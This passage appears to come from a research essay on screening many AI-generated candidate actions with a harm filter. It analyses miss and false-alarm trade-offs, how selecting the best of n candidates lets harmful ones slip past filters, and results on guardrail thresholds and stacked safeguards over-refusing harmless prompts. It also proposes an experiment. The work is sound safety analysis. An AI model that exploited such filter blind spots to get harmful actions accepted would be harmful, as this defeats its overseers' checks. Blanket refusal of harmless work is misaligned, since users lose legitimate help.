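| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 76% |

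A separation of three units is plausible. Under the same model, the error rates of Claude Code's filter correspond to a separation of 2.9 units for the first stage and 3.6 for the full filter, although the miss rates come from only 52 actions. At 3.6 units, lowering the miss rate from 17% to 1% would raise the false alarm rate from 0.4% to about 10%, and lowering the miss rate further to 0.1% would raise the false alarm rate to about 30%.

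A filter with blind spots has to reject far more harmless candidates to reach a low miss rate. Suppose 5% of harmful candidates get the same scores as harmless ones, while the rest score three units higher, as before. Reaching a miss rate of 1% then means rejecting 80% of harmless candidates instead of 25%. Because the 5% score like harmless candidates, the filter can catch most of them only by rejecting most harmless candidates too.

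Whether a false alarm matters depends on what happens after it. If a person has to decide on each blocked action, a rate of 54% defeats the purpose of automation. If the system just draws again, false alarms mainly add computing, but the extra draws also raise *n*. With a harmful rate of 0.1%, a designer who wants 1,000 accepted candidates to choose from would have to draw nearly 2,900 and lower the miss rate to about 0.035%, and the false-alarm rate would rise to 65%.

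Reducing the number of candidates often sacrifices less than making the filter stricter. Going from 1,000 candidates to 100 permits a miss rate ten times higher, which would cut false alarms from 54% to 25% in the third row of the table. If the quality of candidates is normally distributed and the system can measure it perfectly, the best of 1,000 is on average only about 0.7 standard deviations better than the best of 100.

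Benchmarks can hide the drawbacks of a strict threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested one guardrail at different thresholds and found the expected trade-off between answering harmful prompts and refusing legitimate ones. Results changed less with the threshold on AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts, than on a more difficult set, so a developer who tested only on AdvBench would underestimate how much the threshold matters. The best threshold for classifying prompts was not necessarily the best for the whole system. The usual summary scores don't account for *n* or for how rare harm is in use.

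Stacking filters can also block many harmless prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards together, the safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% estimated from each one's separate refusal rate.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would screen an ordinary generator's candidates with a harm filter, vary the number of candidates, and count how often the system acts on a harmful one. Wachi and colleagues came close to this. They drew 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 8B, and picked the accepted answer that a reward model scored highest. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was harmful.

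With one candidate, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were harmful. With 256 candidates, 13.4% of the answers chosen by one reward model were harmful, compared with 6.8% for another. Both reward models chose from the same candidates, screened by the same filter, so the difference came entirely from how they ranked the accepted answers. This supports the view that selection matters most, but also shows that it can reduce the risk.

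The researchers also separated two ways a harmful answer could be chosen. With 256 candidates, in only 1.6% of cases was every accepted answer harmful. In a further 11.7% of cases under the first reward model, and 5.3% under the second, some accepted answers were harmless, but a harmful one scored highest. With a different filter and the first reward model, the share of harmful choices rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, with standard errors of about one point each.

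In theory the rise can be much steeper. In a simulation by the same researchers, 1% of candidates were misses, and their scores varied five times as much as those of safe candidates. The share of harmful choices rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. When the scores of misses and safe candidates varied equally, the share fell to zero by 32 candidates.

The generator in the main experiment wasn't trying to defeat the filter, but all the prompts came from collections of harmful requests, so the starting rate of 9.1% is probably far higher than it would be on ordinary work. The mistakes may also be of a different kind. The judge was an automated classifier, and the researchers did not treat its verdicts as ground truth. No published experiment appears to have varied *n* in this way on an agent's ordinary tasks.

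Such an experiment could draw 1,000 candidate actions for each of 3,000 tasks sampled from real use, and store each action with its harm score and its task score. The researchers could then use the same candidates to calculate which action a system would have chosen from 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 of them. They would compare three rules: picking at random among accepted actions, picking the action with the lowest predicted harm, and picking the action with the highest task score. People would review only the chosen actions, without knowing which rule was used or how many candidates there were.

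If no chosen action were harmful, even with 1,000 candidates, the rate of harmful choices on similar tasks would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the rate rose with *n* under the task-score rule but stayed flat under random choice, that would show that selection was the main danger. Low rates under every rule would support the view that attack results overstate the risk. To test the view that any filter eventually fails, the researchers would also need to review a sample of the accepted actions that no rule chose, since some systems carry out every accepted action.

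Repeating the experiment with a copy of the generator trained on the filter's verdicts would show how much that training changes the result. Testing retries that take earlier refusals into account would need separate live runs, because candidates drawn in advance can't depend on those refusals.
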